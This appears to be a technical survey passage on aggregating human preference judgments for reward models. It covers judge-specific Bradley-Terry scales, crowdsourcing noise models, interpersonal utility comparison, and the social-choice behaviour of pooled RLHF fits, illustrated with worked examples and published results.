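P(judge k prefers i to j) = σ(gₖ(uᵢ − uⱼ)).

For a score gap of 1, a judge with a scale of 0.5 prefers the better item 62% of the time. A scale of 1 gives 73% and a scale of 2 gives 88%. A judge with a scale of 0 chooses at random.

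### Leniency cancels but the scale does not

Suppose judge k's impression of item i is

aₖuᵢ + bₖ + noise.

Here bₖ is the judge's leniency, aₖ is how strongly the judge responds to differences in value, and sₖ is the spread of the noise. Leniency cancels in a comparison, which leaves aₖ(uᵢ − uⱼ) plus noise. For example, a teacher who gives every essay ten marks more than a colleague would still pick the same essay from any pair. If the noise has the distribution that gives the Bradley-Terry formula, the judge's scale is gₖ = aₖ/sₖ. A teacher who reads carelessly has a larger sₖ, and therefore a smaller scale, and would sometimes pick a different essay.

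Pooling judges with different scales distorts the scores even when the judges agree about everything else. Suppose each judge follows a Bradley-Terry model exactly, A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C. Half the judges have a scale of 0.5 and the other half have a scale of 2. Together they prefer A to B 75% of the time, and B to C equally often. From those two rates, a Bradley-Terry model with one scale predicts that they prefer A to C 90% of the time, but the true figure is 86%.

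### Caring more or choosing more consistently

Comparisons determine only the product of a judge's scale and the gap in value, as the first section showed for a whole panel. A judge who prefers one poem to another 73% of the time may feel a difference of 1 between them and have a scale of 1, or feel a difference of 0.5 and have a scale of 2. More comparisons would give a more precise estimate of the 73%, but would not show whether the judge feels a larger difference or chooses more consistently.

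If all the judges share the same scores, comparisons determine the ratio of their scales. A judge who prefers A to B 88% of the time then has twice the scale of one who prefers A 73% of the time. The overall unit is still arbitrary, so analysts fix it with a further convention, such as setting the average scale to 1.

Comparisons can also show that two judges differ by more than scale. Suppose the first judge's log-odds are 1 for A over B and 0.5 for B over C. If the second judge's log-odds are 2 and 1, the judges differ only by a factor of two. But if the second judge's are 2 and 0.2, no single factor relates the two sets of log-odds, so the judges must value different things.

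Researchers who study how people choose products and travel routes have the same problem. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere described it in a 1993 article on the scale parameter in logit models, the family that includes Bradley-Terry. Suppose that in one survey an extra euro lowers the log-odds of choosing a route by 0.2, and an extra ten minutes lowers them by 0.4. In a second survey, in another city, the figures are 0.4 and 0.8. People in the second city may care twice as much about both money and time, or they may choose with half as much noise. Swait and Louviere's test first checks whether one group's coefficients are a constant multiple of the other's. If the data are compatible with that, it then checks whether the multiple is 1.

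Ratios of coefficients avoid this problem because the scale cancels out. In both cities, ten minutes are worth two euros. But measuring everything in euros doesn't show who cares more, because a euro usually matters less to a rich commuter than to a poor one.

### Comparing utilities between people

Economists and philosophers study whether one person can gain more from an outcome than another loses, and how anyone would know. They call this general question the interpersonal comparison of utility.

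One view is that comparisons of satisfaction between people have no factual content. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation could show whether one person's satisfaction exceeds another's, so anyone who compares them is making a value judgment. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that the comparison has no meaning. In this argument, utility is a summary of one person's choices. Multiplying all of that person's utilities by ten would leave every choice the same, but it could change which person appears to gain more.

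A second answer is to normalize each person's scale. The best-known method sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, which gives everyone an equal range and requires no knowledge of anyone's feelings. But suppose the only options are fish and curry, Ann slightly prefers fish, and Ben is allergic to it. Ann gains 1 from fish and Ben gains 1 from curry, so the rule rates the two dishes as equally good. The result also depends on the menu, because adding a dish that Ann detests would shrink her gap between fish and curry, and curry would win. The rule is easier to defend as a way of giving people equal influence than as a measurement of how much they care.

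The third answer is that evidence from outside the choices can support a comparison. John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that people can imagine themselves in another person's position, and that it is reasonable to expect people to react similarly after allowing for differences in taste and upbringing. Such evidence includes Ben's medical history and how much each of them would give up to avoid the wrong dish. A sceptic will reply that these signs help only if they accompany similar feelings in different people, and that no choice can test whether they do. Harsanyi's side can answer that everyone already relies on this assumption when judging that another person is in pain. The two sides disagree about whether that everyday inference is good enough to compare how strongly different people feel.

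A model that gives judges separate scales but shared scores is normalized by assuming that the gap between two items is the same for every judge. It attributes all remaining differences between judges to how consistent they are. This is reasonable when judges are estimating something with a right answer, such as which text is harder to read. But when they are saying which poem they like better, whether the gap is the same for every judge is in dispute, and the model assumes that it is.

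### Two models of unreliable judges

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced CrowdBT, which gives each judge k a probability ηₖ of reporting the true preference instead of its opposite:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = ηₖ σ(uᵢ − uⱼ) + (1 − ηₖ) σ(uⱼ − uᵢ).

A judge with η = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At η = 0.5 every probability is one half, so the judge's choices have no effect on the scores. At η = 0 the judge always reports the opposite of the true preference, and the model reverses those answers. Christiano and colleagues assumed that judges comparing their video clips answer at random 10% of the time, which is the same formula with η = 0.95 for every judge.

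*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the formula with gₖ from the start of this section and calls it the heterogeneous Bradley-Terry-Luce model. The paper derives the formula by dividing the noise in judge k's impressions by gₖ.

The two models describe different kinds of error. In CrowdBT, an unreliable judge sometimes gives the wrong answer however obvious the right one is. In the heterogeneous model, the judge has a blurred view of the items and makes mistakes mainly on close pairs. Here are two judges who are about equally reliable when the items are close:

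| Score gap | CrowdBT, η = 0.8 | Heterogeneous model, g = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 77% | 86% |
| 6 | 80% | 97% |

Easy pairs therefore show which description suits a judge better.

Both models give unreliable judges less influence. In the heterogeneous model, the information from a comparison between evenly matched items is proportional to g², where g is the judge's scale. A judge with a scale of 0.5 therefore counts for one sixteenth as much as a judge with a scale of 2.

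In both models, the comparisons alone can't show which end of the ranking is the top, because reversing all the scores and turning every reliable judge into an unreliable one fits the data equally well. Both methods therefore start by assuming that every judge is reliable, which works if most of them are. Chen and colleagues simulated a crowd whose members gave the right answer only a third of the time on average. Using thousands of comparisons, CrowdBT put 11% of pairs in the right order when it started from this assumption, and 90% when it started from each judge's accuracy on five pairs with known answers.

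Jin and colleagues tested the models on 20 simulated items and nine judges, three of whom were at least as accurate as the other six. The last three columns give the rank correlation between the fitted order and the true one, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Scales of the three and the six | Comparisons per judge | One scale | CrowdBT | Heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0.25 | about 300 | 0.879 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
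| 2.5 and 2.5 | about 300 | 0.933 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| 10 and 0.25 | about 76 | 0.712 | 0.884 | 0.882 |
| 2.5 and 1 | about 76 | 0.708 | 0.696 | 0.702 |

Estimating a separate scale for each judge helps a great deal when judges differ greatly in consistency. When the judges are alike, or differ modestly and make few comparisons, estimating the nine extra parameters makes the results slightly worse. The simulated judges followed the heterogeneous model exactly, so they differed only in consistency.

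The gain was smaller with real people. Chen and colleagues asked 624 online workers which of two texts was harder to read and collected 12,728 comparisons. Experts had already graded the texts from 1 to 12. With the best setting for each method, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model ordered 68.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 68.6% for a model with a separate noise level for each worker and 69.8% for CrowdBT. No worker made more than 40 comparisons, so the estimates of individual reliability were rough.

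### When an inconsistent judge has a point

The main objection to these models is that a low scale need not mean poor judgment. Suppose nine judges choose poems for their imagery and a tenth chooses them for their rhymes. If rhyme and imagery are unrelated in these poems, the tenth judge agrees with the others about half the time. The heterogeneous model gives that judge a scale near zero and CrowdBT gives an η near 0.5, the same as for someone who clicks at random. A judge who sincerely prefers the poems the others dislike gets a negative scale, just like a saboteur. (The next section covers whole groups with opposed preferences.)

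A judge who is nearly indifferent also gets a low scale. Whether that judge should have less influence depends on the purpose of the scores. If the aim is to please people as much as possible overall, it makes sense to give less influence to someone who hardly cares. But a judge who cares a great deal and finds the poems hard to tell apart can have the same scale, and that judge is worse off with less influence.

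The models' developers mostly intended them for other uses. Jin and colleagues tested their method on judgments of which of two countries has more people, because that question has an agreed answer, while film rankings depend on personal taste.

Extra data can partly separate these cases. A developer can show judges some pairs twice, some time apart, and can add test pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, such as a poem against a string of random words:

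| Judge | Agrees with the other judges | Repeats own earlier choice | Passes the test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | About half the time | About half the time | About half the time |
| Nearly indifferent between the poems | Little more than half | Little more than half | Nearly always |
| Uses another criterion | About half the time | Nearly always | Nearly always |

The judge who cares but can't tell the poems apart would have the same results as the indifferent judge. Distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as how much time or money each would spend to get the preferred poem.

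Small differences are also hard to detect with repeated pairs. A judge who prefers one item 73% of the time makes the same choice both times in 61% of repeats, compared with 50% for a judge who chooses at random. Telling these two judges apart reliably takes well over a hundred repeats, and judges may remember their earlier choices.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, interpret a judge's scale as commitment, which the annotator chooses and the company cannot see. The company estimates it from test items called "golden questions" and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough. They conclude that golden questions should have nearly certain answers and should look like ordinary questions, so that annotators can't save their effort for the test. In experiments with paid online workers, such questions revealed annotators' behaviour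 better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to give a particular answer.

Liu and colleagues use a reward model to find questions with nearly certain answers. This could still confuse disagreement with carelessness, because a reward model trained on majority preferences may assign a probability near 1 to an answer that a thoughtful minority rejects. A test pair distinguishes the two only if people with different criteria would all give the same answer.

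### Ratings, where leniency matters

When judges give marks instead of comparing responses, their leniency no longer cancels out. If a lenient judge gives response A 80 out of 100 and a strict judge gives response C 60, C may still be the better response. To combine the marks, an analyst has to estimate how lenient each judge is and how widely each judge spreads marks.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, does this for people who rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100. The method takes the score r that a reward model gives each response and fits a line for each rater,

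rating = aₖr + bₖ + noise.

A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls each rater's slope towards the average slope. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

ω = τ²/(τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of the true slopes across raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose the average slope is 10, a rater's own estimate is 20 and τ² is 25. If V is 75 after six ratings, ω is 0.25 and the adjusted slope is 12.5. With nine times as many similar ratings, V falls to about 8.3, ω rises to 0.75 and the adjusted slope is 17.5. The method treats leniency in the same way.

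Raj tested it on 1,394 people in PRISM, a dataset that records who gave each rating. The table gives the typical error in predicting ratings that the fit had not used:

| Method | Error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines, pulled towards the average | 23.33 |

The full method reduced the error by 8.6%, from 25.52 to 23.33. Most of that came from adjusting for leniency, which reduced the error by 7.5% on its own, while adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. The gain from leniency appeared even after Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, because knowing that someone marks generously helps to predict their marks whatever they are marking. On a second dataset, of harmfulness ratings, the full method reduced the error by 9.7%, but adjusting only leniency or only the slopes increased it.

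When a rater's slope is positive, the adjustment keeps the responses in the same order, so the model still predicts that the rater will prefer the same one. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with or without the adjustment. The adjustment can change how confident the prediction is, and the average log loss on pairs fell by 5.7%, although the loss on a typical pair hardly changed. Raj links this gain to raters with unusual leniency, but if one rater judged both responses in a pair, leniency cancels out, so the slopes are a likelier source.

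The method needs at least five ratings per person to outperform a single shared line, and with three it does worse. It also made predictions worse for 28% of raters. It moves estimates furthest towards the average for people with few ratings, so if a dataset contains few ratings from members of a minority, the method will discard more of what is distinctive about them. Demographic categories cannot replace individual data. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender was clearly associated with leniency, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

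Another way to remove leniency is to convert each judge's ratings into comparisons. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, asked eight psychiatrists to rate five possible answers to questions about triage and medical records, on sliders from 0 to 100. The psychiatrists completed 657 sets of ratings for 57 questions that had no single right answer. Within each set, an answer wins against every answer rated lower, and ties are dropped. Ratings of 90, 60, 60, 20 and 5 therefore produce nine comparisons, and a more lenient judge who rated every answer 5 points higher would produce the same nine.

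Lamparth and colleagues then fitted

P(judge k prefers i to j) = σ(cₖ + gₖ(uᵢ − uⱼ)).

They regard most differences between the psychiatrists as legitimate, since some psychiatrists are stricter than others about what counts as an acceptable answer. They therefore allowed only a moderate correction, keeping every scale between 0.5 and 2 and adding penalties that pull the scales towards 1. The final preference probabilities use only the shared scores.

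The constant cₖ favours whichever answer the analyst lists first in a pair. It does not measure leniency, which has already cancelled. All eight constants were positive, which Lamparth and colleagues interpret as a tendency to single out one answer. The constants could also be positive because winners were listed first more often than losers.

As a check, they compared the model's rankings with the answer that each question's author considered best. The model with judge-specific terms always ranked that answer in the top three, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranked it last for at least one question. This is weak evidence for the more complex model, because a single question can decide the result and the author's choice is only one expert's opinion. Some of the authors were also raters.

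Converting ratings into comparisons discards the size of the gaps between them. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking the order from people and the gaps from a predictive model. The method fits the judges' comparisons with judge-specific scales, keeps only the resulting ranking, and then changes the predictive model's scores as little as possible to match it. If the judges rank four items from worst to best and the model scores them 2, 5, 4 and 9, the adjusted scores are 2, 4.5, 4.5 and 9.

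On the reading-level data, the predictive model alone had a mean squared error of 29.0. The table shows three ways of combining the judges:

| Model of the judges | Rank correlation with true levels | Squared error, judges alone | Squared error, judges and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale | 0.340 | 7.76 | 8.10 |
| CrowdBT | 0.354 | 8.30 | 7.56 |
| Judge-specific scales | 0.375 | 8.66 | 8.12 |

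Giving each judge a separate scale produced the best ranking but not the smallest error. When all judges shared one scale, adding the predictive model slightly increased the error.

A second test used 300 people's judgments of the number of dots in 30 images, and a program that counted dots in damaged copies of the images. Combining the two sources reduced the program's squared error from 11.75 to about 9.6. For every kind of damage, correcting the program with people's rankings preserved the true order better than correcting it with their average numerical estimates.

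Xie and colleagues prove that when judges use different scales, estimating each judge's scale gives more precise scores in large samples than assuming a common one. They assume that all the judges share the same underlying scores. They defend this assumption for tasks such as rating the difficulty of delivery routes, where they attribute disagreement to expertise rather than taste. They leave for future work the case where experts fall into groups and more than one ranking is needed.

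## What a pooled fit returns when groups of people disagree

Judges with different scales can still agree about which responses are better. When they disagree, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their pooled choices still returns a single set of scores, even though no single set describes all the judges.

Suppose 55% of judges rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Every judge chooses according to their own ranking, and a developer collects the same large number of comparisons for each pair. The table shows how often the response in each row wins:

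| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 | 0.68 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 | −0.84 |

A majority prefers A to each rival, but the fit puts B first. It gives B a 63% chance of beating A, although only 45% of judges prefer B to A. If the developer removes C and fits the model again, A comes first, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

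### Why the fit ranks responses by average win rate

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a pooled fit of this kind ranks responses by their Borda scores, meaning their average chance of beating the other responses in the set. The name comes from the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival placed lower on a ballot. They apply the result to what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't included in the reward model's input, such as who the judge is.

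The proof starts from the fact that, at the maximum, each response's expected wins equal its actual wins. Let

f(t) = Σ σ(t − u_c),

where the sum runs over every response c in the set. If judges compare all pairs equally often, a response with score u has a sum of win rates equal to f(u) − 1/2, where the 1/2 removes the response's comparison with itself. The function f is the same for every response and always rises with t. A response with a higher sum of win rates must therefore have a higher score. A ridge penalty only adds a multiple of t to f, so the order still holds.

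The theorem requires enough data for the observed win rates to match the true ones, a separate free score for each response, and the same mix of opponents for all responses.

The last condition gives whoever chooses the pairs some control over the ranking. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair at random from a pool, and C makes up a share c of that pool. B's Borda score then exceeds A's by 0.5c − 0.05, so B comes first only if C makes up more than 10% of the pool. With the same judges, B comes first if the language model that fills the pool writes C 20% of the time, but A does if it writes C 5% of the time. When the frequencies of pairs vary in a less regular way, the fit may not follow average win rates at all, because a response can have a high win rate from meeting weak opponents.

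Real reward models don't meet the condition that each response's score can be set freely, because one network scores every response. As a result, the fitted model can reverse even a unanimous preference. Suppose the reward must be a constant multiple of an answer's length, and everyone prefers a ten-line answer to a one-line answer and a one-line answer to a two-line answer. The best fit rewards length, because the longer answer wins two of the three comparisons and is much longer in both. It therefore scores the two-line answer above the one-line answer, although everyone prefers the one-line answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports a theorem by Ge and colleagues that, for a wide class of losses including the Bradley-Terry loss, a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse a unanimous preference.

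### Compromise, majorities and average benefit

The case for B is that nobody ranks it last, since 45% of judges rank it first and the rest rank it second, whereas 45% rank A last. Borda's rule tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others reject. A developer may want this for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer, though critics object that the rule rewards bland responses.

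Supporters of majority rule object that A would win a vote against either rival, and they can point out that including C changes the result although no judge ranks it first. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that ranking by these sums also rewards insincere answers. If slightly more than 35% of the judges, all from the group that prefers A, pretended to prefer C to B, B's sum would fall below 1.10 and A would come first.

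Utilitarians object that neither the Borda score nor a majority vote reflects how much people care. When each judge follows a fixed ranking, a response's Borda score is the average, over judges, of the share of alternatives it beats in that judge's ranking. Moving up one place in a judge's ranking therefore adds the same amount to the score whether the judge barely notices the difference or has an education that depends on it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. A reward model trained on their choices would teach the chatbot to leave out information that the poorer students badly need.

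The fit can rank first a response that loses on both majority preference and average benefit. In another of their examples, response A has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. B has a value of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and C has a value of 2 for everyone. A has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and wins 60% of its comparisons with each. But the fit ranks B first because B wins 90% of its comparisons with C, as in the similar example from Xing.

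Even when people disagree, the fit usually ranks responses by their average utility if people's departures from that average have the same distribution for every response and are independent between responses. A response that divides people sharply, as A does here, violates that assumption.

In general, no algorithm can tell from comparisons alone which response is better on average. Suppose half of people prefer B to A, and the other half prefer A. In one population, B's supporters gain 3 from it and its opponents lose 1, so B is better on average by 1. In another, the supporters gain 1 and the opponents lose 3, so B is worse by 1. Both populations produce the same even split in comparisons. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove a similar result for judges who each follow a Bradley-Terry model. With only two judges and two responses, the error in the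 estimated average reward can be arbitrarily large, however much data the developer collects.

### Near-duplicate responses

Adding paraphrases of a response changes the mix of opponents. In the opening example, suppose the pool contains nine paraphrases of B instead of one version, and judges treat them all alike. C is now one of eleven responses, less than 10% of the pool, so A comes first. Nine paraphrases of A would have the same effect.

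Language models produce many paraphrases, but the number of paraphrases is weak evidence of what people want. Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding a copy of a candidate doesn't change the outcome. Procaccia and colleagues adapt this to reward models. They call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response close enough to an existing one changes no existing score by more than a chosen tolerance, and the two similar responses get nearly equal scores. They prove that the usual fit with a ridge penalty fails this test.

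Their remedy gives less weight to responses with close neighbours. It represents each response as a point in space, using a numerical summary of its text, and weights the response by the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response. It then multiplies the loss for each pair by the weights of both responses.

For example, three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last one at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The original and its copy get weights of 0.025 and 0.395, so together they count for about as much as the original did alone. The new fit ranks responses by a weighted average win rate. Procaccia and colleagues prove that it is robust to approximate clones if each judge's rewards change smoothly from point to point.

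They illustrated the method with descriptions of Paris that emphasised food, art or romance. A language model wrote the descriptions and also played three types of judge. With the ordinary fit, adding near-copies shifted the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weighted fit, the averages hardly changed. The example shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it affects real training data.

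The guarantee depends on how well distance in the chosen space matches what people care about. Adding the word "not" to a medical answer may barely move it in that space and still make it dangerous. The weights also give every region of the space equal importance, so a bizarre response with no neighbours can receive a large weight. Removing the effect of copies also leaves open the choice between compromise and majority rule. If A, B and C each occupy a third of the space, the weighted fit still puts B first.

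### How much average utility a rule can lose

Distortion measures the worst loss of average utility that a rule can cause. Suppose each person's utility for each response lies between 0 and 1, and each person chooses one response over another with probability σ(g × utility difference), with the same scale g for everyone. Many sets of utilities could have produced the same pooled win rates. For each set, the relevant ratio is the highest average utility of any response divided by the average utility of what the rule chooses. The distortion is the largest value this ratio can take.

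For example, let g be 10. For 30% of people, response Y is worth 1 and response X is worth 0. For the other 70%, X is worth 0.1 and Y is worth 0. Almost everyone in the first group chooses Y, while people in the second group choose X 73% of the time. X therefore wins 0.7 × 73% ≈ 51% of all comparisons, and the pooled fit ranks it first. Yet X's average utility is only 0.07, while Y's is 0.30, about 4.3 times as high. The comparisons don't reflect this difference because a utility gap of 0.1 already raises the chance of choosing the preferred response from 50% to 73%, and a gap ten times as large raises it only to almost 100%.

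*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports bounds that Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved in 2025. They hold approximately when g is large:

| Rule | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward, maximised without a KL penalty | At least g, and at most a constant times g² |
| Any rule that uses one comparison per person | At least g/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | At most g/2 |

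Nash learning uses pairwise win rates directly instead of fitting scores. It trains a model whose responses do as well as possible against those of any other model. With the judges in the opening example, the trained model would always write A. If majorities formed a cycle, it would randomize among several responses.

The bounds show that the standard method's worst case is at least about twice as bad as necessary, but they don't show how it performs on typical data. Nash learning would also choose X in the example above. The calculation assumes that utilities between 0 and 1 mean the same thing for everyone and that everyone is equally consistent. Comparisons can't establish either assumption.

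### Why a single label per pair looks better

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works well in practice if its reward models fail so many of the standard axioms, or requirements, of social choice theory. The table compares an ordinary pooled fit with one in which the developer first replaces all judgments on each pair with a single majority verdict. In both fits, each response has its own freely adjustable score, and every pair appears equally often in the data.

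| Axiom | Pooled judgments | Majority verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality: a response that everyone prefers to another ranks above it | Yes | Yes |
| Majority consistency: a response that most people rank first comes first | No | Yes |
| Condorcet consistency: a response that beats every rival by majority comes first | No | Yes |
| Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority verdicts form a ranking, the fit returns it | No | Yes |

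When each comparison records only the majority's choice, the fit ranks responses by how many rivals they beat, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the opening example, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none. The drawback is that a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous vote.

Xiao and colleagues argue that developers already get some of these benefits because they usually pay only one person to judge each pair. Every observed win rate is then 0 or 1, so ranking responses by average win rate gives the same order as ranking them by the number of rivals they beat. If every pair has been judged by exactly one person and one response has won all its comparisons, the fit ranks that response first.

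But the winner according to these labels may not be the majority's choice. Suppose a different randomly chosen judge labels each pair in the opening example. A beats both rivals with probability 0.55 × 0.55, or 30%. B beats both 45% of the time. In the remaining 25% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three responses get the same score. So the fit is more likely to put B first than to put A first, even though A is the majority winner.

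Xiao and colleagues call the match with majority rule "largely incidental", a result of the cost of labels. Their result also assumes that every pair is labeled and that each response's score can be set independently, conditions that reward networks don't meet. If the same disagreement recurs across many prompts, a network in effect averages over many judges, as the ordinary pooled fit does. The argument therefore applies to one special kind of dataset and only weakly explains RLHF's success. Agreement among judges on most everyday requests may matter more.

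They also question whether a language model needs a single winner. If 60% of people prefer one of two responses, the language model could write it 60% of the time. For more than two responses, a Bradley-Terry fit can provide such probabilities only if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the opening example they don't. 55% of people prefer A to B and 55% prefer A to C, so a fit that matched both figures would make B and C equally likely, although everyone prefers B to C.

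### Why pairs can hide the groups

Pooled comparisons often contain too little information to solve this problem by identifying the groups and modeling them separately. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score. Yet the natural compromise is B in the first population and A in the second.

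Asking people to pick the best of three would distinguish the two populations, because nobody in the first would pick B and nobody in the second would pick A. Two comparisons from the same person would also be enough here, because everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first population but prefers C to B in the second. The developer must record which answers came from the same person, since the pooled answers show only even splits.

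*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes work showing that two pairwise comparisons per person can identify hidden types of annotator if rewards are weighted sums of known features and some further conditions hold. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report a result that identifying the types requires rankings of three or more responses rather than pairwise choices, which is too strong as a general rule.

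Unlinked pairs can sometimes be enough to recover each group's scores and size when each group follows its own Bradley-Terry model. With two groups and three responses, the model has five unknowns: two score gaps for each group and the size of one group. The three pairs give only three win rates. With five responses, there are nine unknowns and ten win rates. Having enough win rates doesn't guarantee a unique answer, but Procaccia and colleagues cite positive results from 2022 that require enough alternatives. Preference datasets for language models rarely compare every pair among five responses to the same prompt.

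Rankings carry more information than pairs, but they also have limits. Zhao, Piech and Xia proved in 2016 that full rankings can identify a mixture of two Plackett-Luce models, the ranking version of Bradley-Terry, with at least four items but not with three. The three-item example above is easier because its people never make mistakes, so each ranking shows which group a person belongs to.

### Asking the same person again

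Repeated comparisons can recover average utility without identifying groups. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies this for leaderboards that rank language models by average utility. The paper assumes that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each model on each task, and chooses by a Bradley-Terry formula with a known scale g that is the same for everyone.

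If each user compares two models once per task, the analyst can estimate only the average chance that users choose each model. Averaging those chances isn't the same as averaging utilities, as the example with X and Y showed. If each user repeats the comparison, the analyst can estimate each user's log-odds and average those instead.

The obvious method estimates each user's utility gap by maximum likelihood, restricts it to the possible range of −1 to 1, and averages the estimates across users. Estimates near the ends of the range can only err towards the middle, which biases the average, and adding more users doesn't remove this bias. To distinguish two models whose average utilities differ by Δ, the method can require on the order of 1/Δ² repeated comparisons from each user for each task.

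A better estimate, for a user who chose the first model in W of d comparisons, is

(H_W − H_(d−W)) / g, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H₀ = 0.

With g = 1, four wins in five give 2.08 − 1 = 1.08, and five in five give 2.28 instead of infinity. The remaining bias shrinks exponentially as d grows, so the required number of repeats grows only as log(1/Δ). If Δ is 0.01, this means about 5 repeats instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. If p is a user's chance of choosing the first model, d answers from each user determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d across users, and no finite number of these averages determines the average log-odds exactly.

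They tested the methods partly on real votes from Chatbot Arena. They sorted the prompts from about 140,000 votes into 30 clusters and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each cluster, so that a language model could have a different score for each kind of prompt. They used the scores of five models to build simulated users. The smallest gap in average utility was 0.005. They then made the task harder by changing the mix of clusters while keeping every model's average utility the same. The obvious method needed many more repeats, but the improved estimate and two other corrected methods were largely unaffected. The experiment compares ways of averaging, so it doesn't show how much real leaderboards differ between clusters.

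One of the corrected methods stops after a random number of comparisons and gives extra weight to the information from longer runs. With simulated users, it needed only 1 to 2.24 comparisons per user and task on average, though occasionally many more. Even that many may be hard to collect, since an earlier Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each across all tasks. People may also remember their first answer, in which case repeating the question adds little information. Because the method uses the same scale for everyone, it treats a more consistent judge as having stronger preferences.

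### Separate rewards and a common scale

If the developer does know the groups, a separate reward model for each avoids mixing their preferences. Choosing one response for everyone then requires some way to combine the rewards. Suppose two groups of equal size have these rewards for three responses:

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
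| Y | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| M | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

M has the highest average reward, and a rule that maximizes the worse-off group's reward also chooses it. Adding 5 to all of group 2's rewards changes no comparison within that group, so the offset is arbitrary. M still has the highest average, but group 1 now has the lower reward for every response. The worst-off-group rule therefore depends only on group 1's rewards and chooses that group's favourite, X.

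Doubling group 2's original rewards instead changes the result of averaging. Y now has the highest average, 2 against 1.8 for M, while the worst-off-group rule still chooses M. Averaging therefore requires a reward gap of 1 to mean the same for both groups, while the worst-off-group rule requires a given level of reward to mean the same for both. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, protects the worst-off group.

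A developer can set the level of each group's rewards by measuring them relative to a reference response, but this assumes that the reference is equally good for both groups. Giving both groups the same range of rewards assumes that they have the same amount at stake.

Voting avoids these assumptions because each reward model only has to rank two responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a method by Halpern and colleagues that fits a small collection of reward models whose votes reproduce the observed split on each pair. The method needs no common scale or list of groups. But the models may not correspond to real groups of people, because either pair of rankings in the example with two populations reproduces the even splits.

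Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of one number. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)).

A response that divides people wins about half its comparisons whether its opponent is good or mediocre, and the model can represent this with a large spread s. In the opening example, A wins 55% of comparisons against each rival, although everyone prefers B to C. The model can fit this by giving A a slightly higher mean than B and a much larger spread. A cautious developer who ranks responses by a low percentile of their reward, such as the 1st, would then put B first and A last.

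Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 with a 7-billion-parameter model, Llama 2, on a mixture of labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Which of the two a label measured was the hidden context. They used another language model to relabel half the data by the opposite criterion, because otherwise the reward model could have guessed the criterion from the prompt. They then checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on 187 prompts that try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving:

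| Reward model and ranking | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, by low point | 20.3% | 66.4% |
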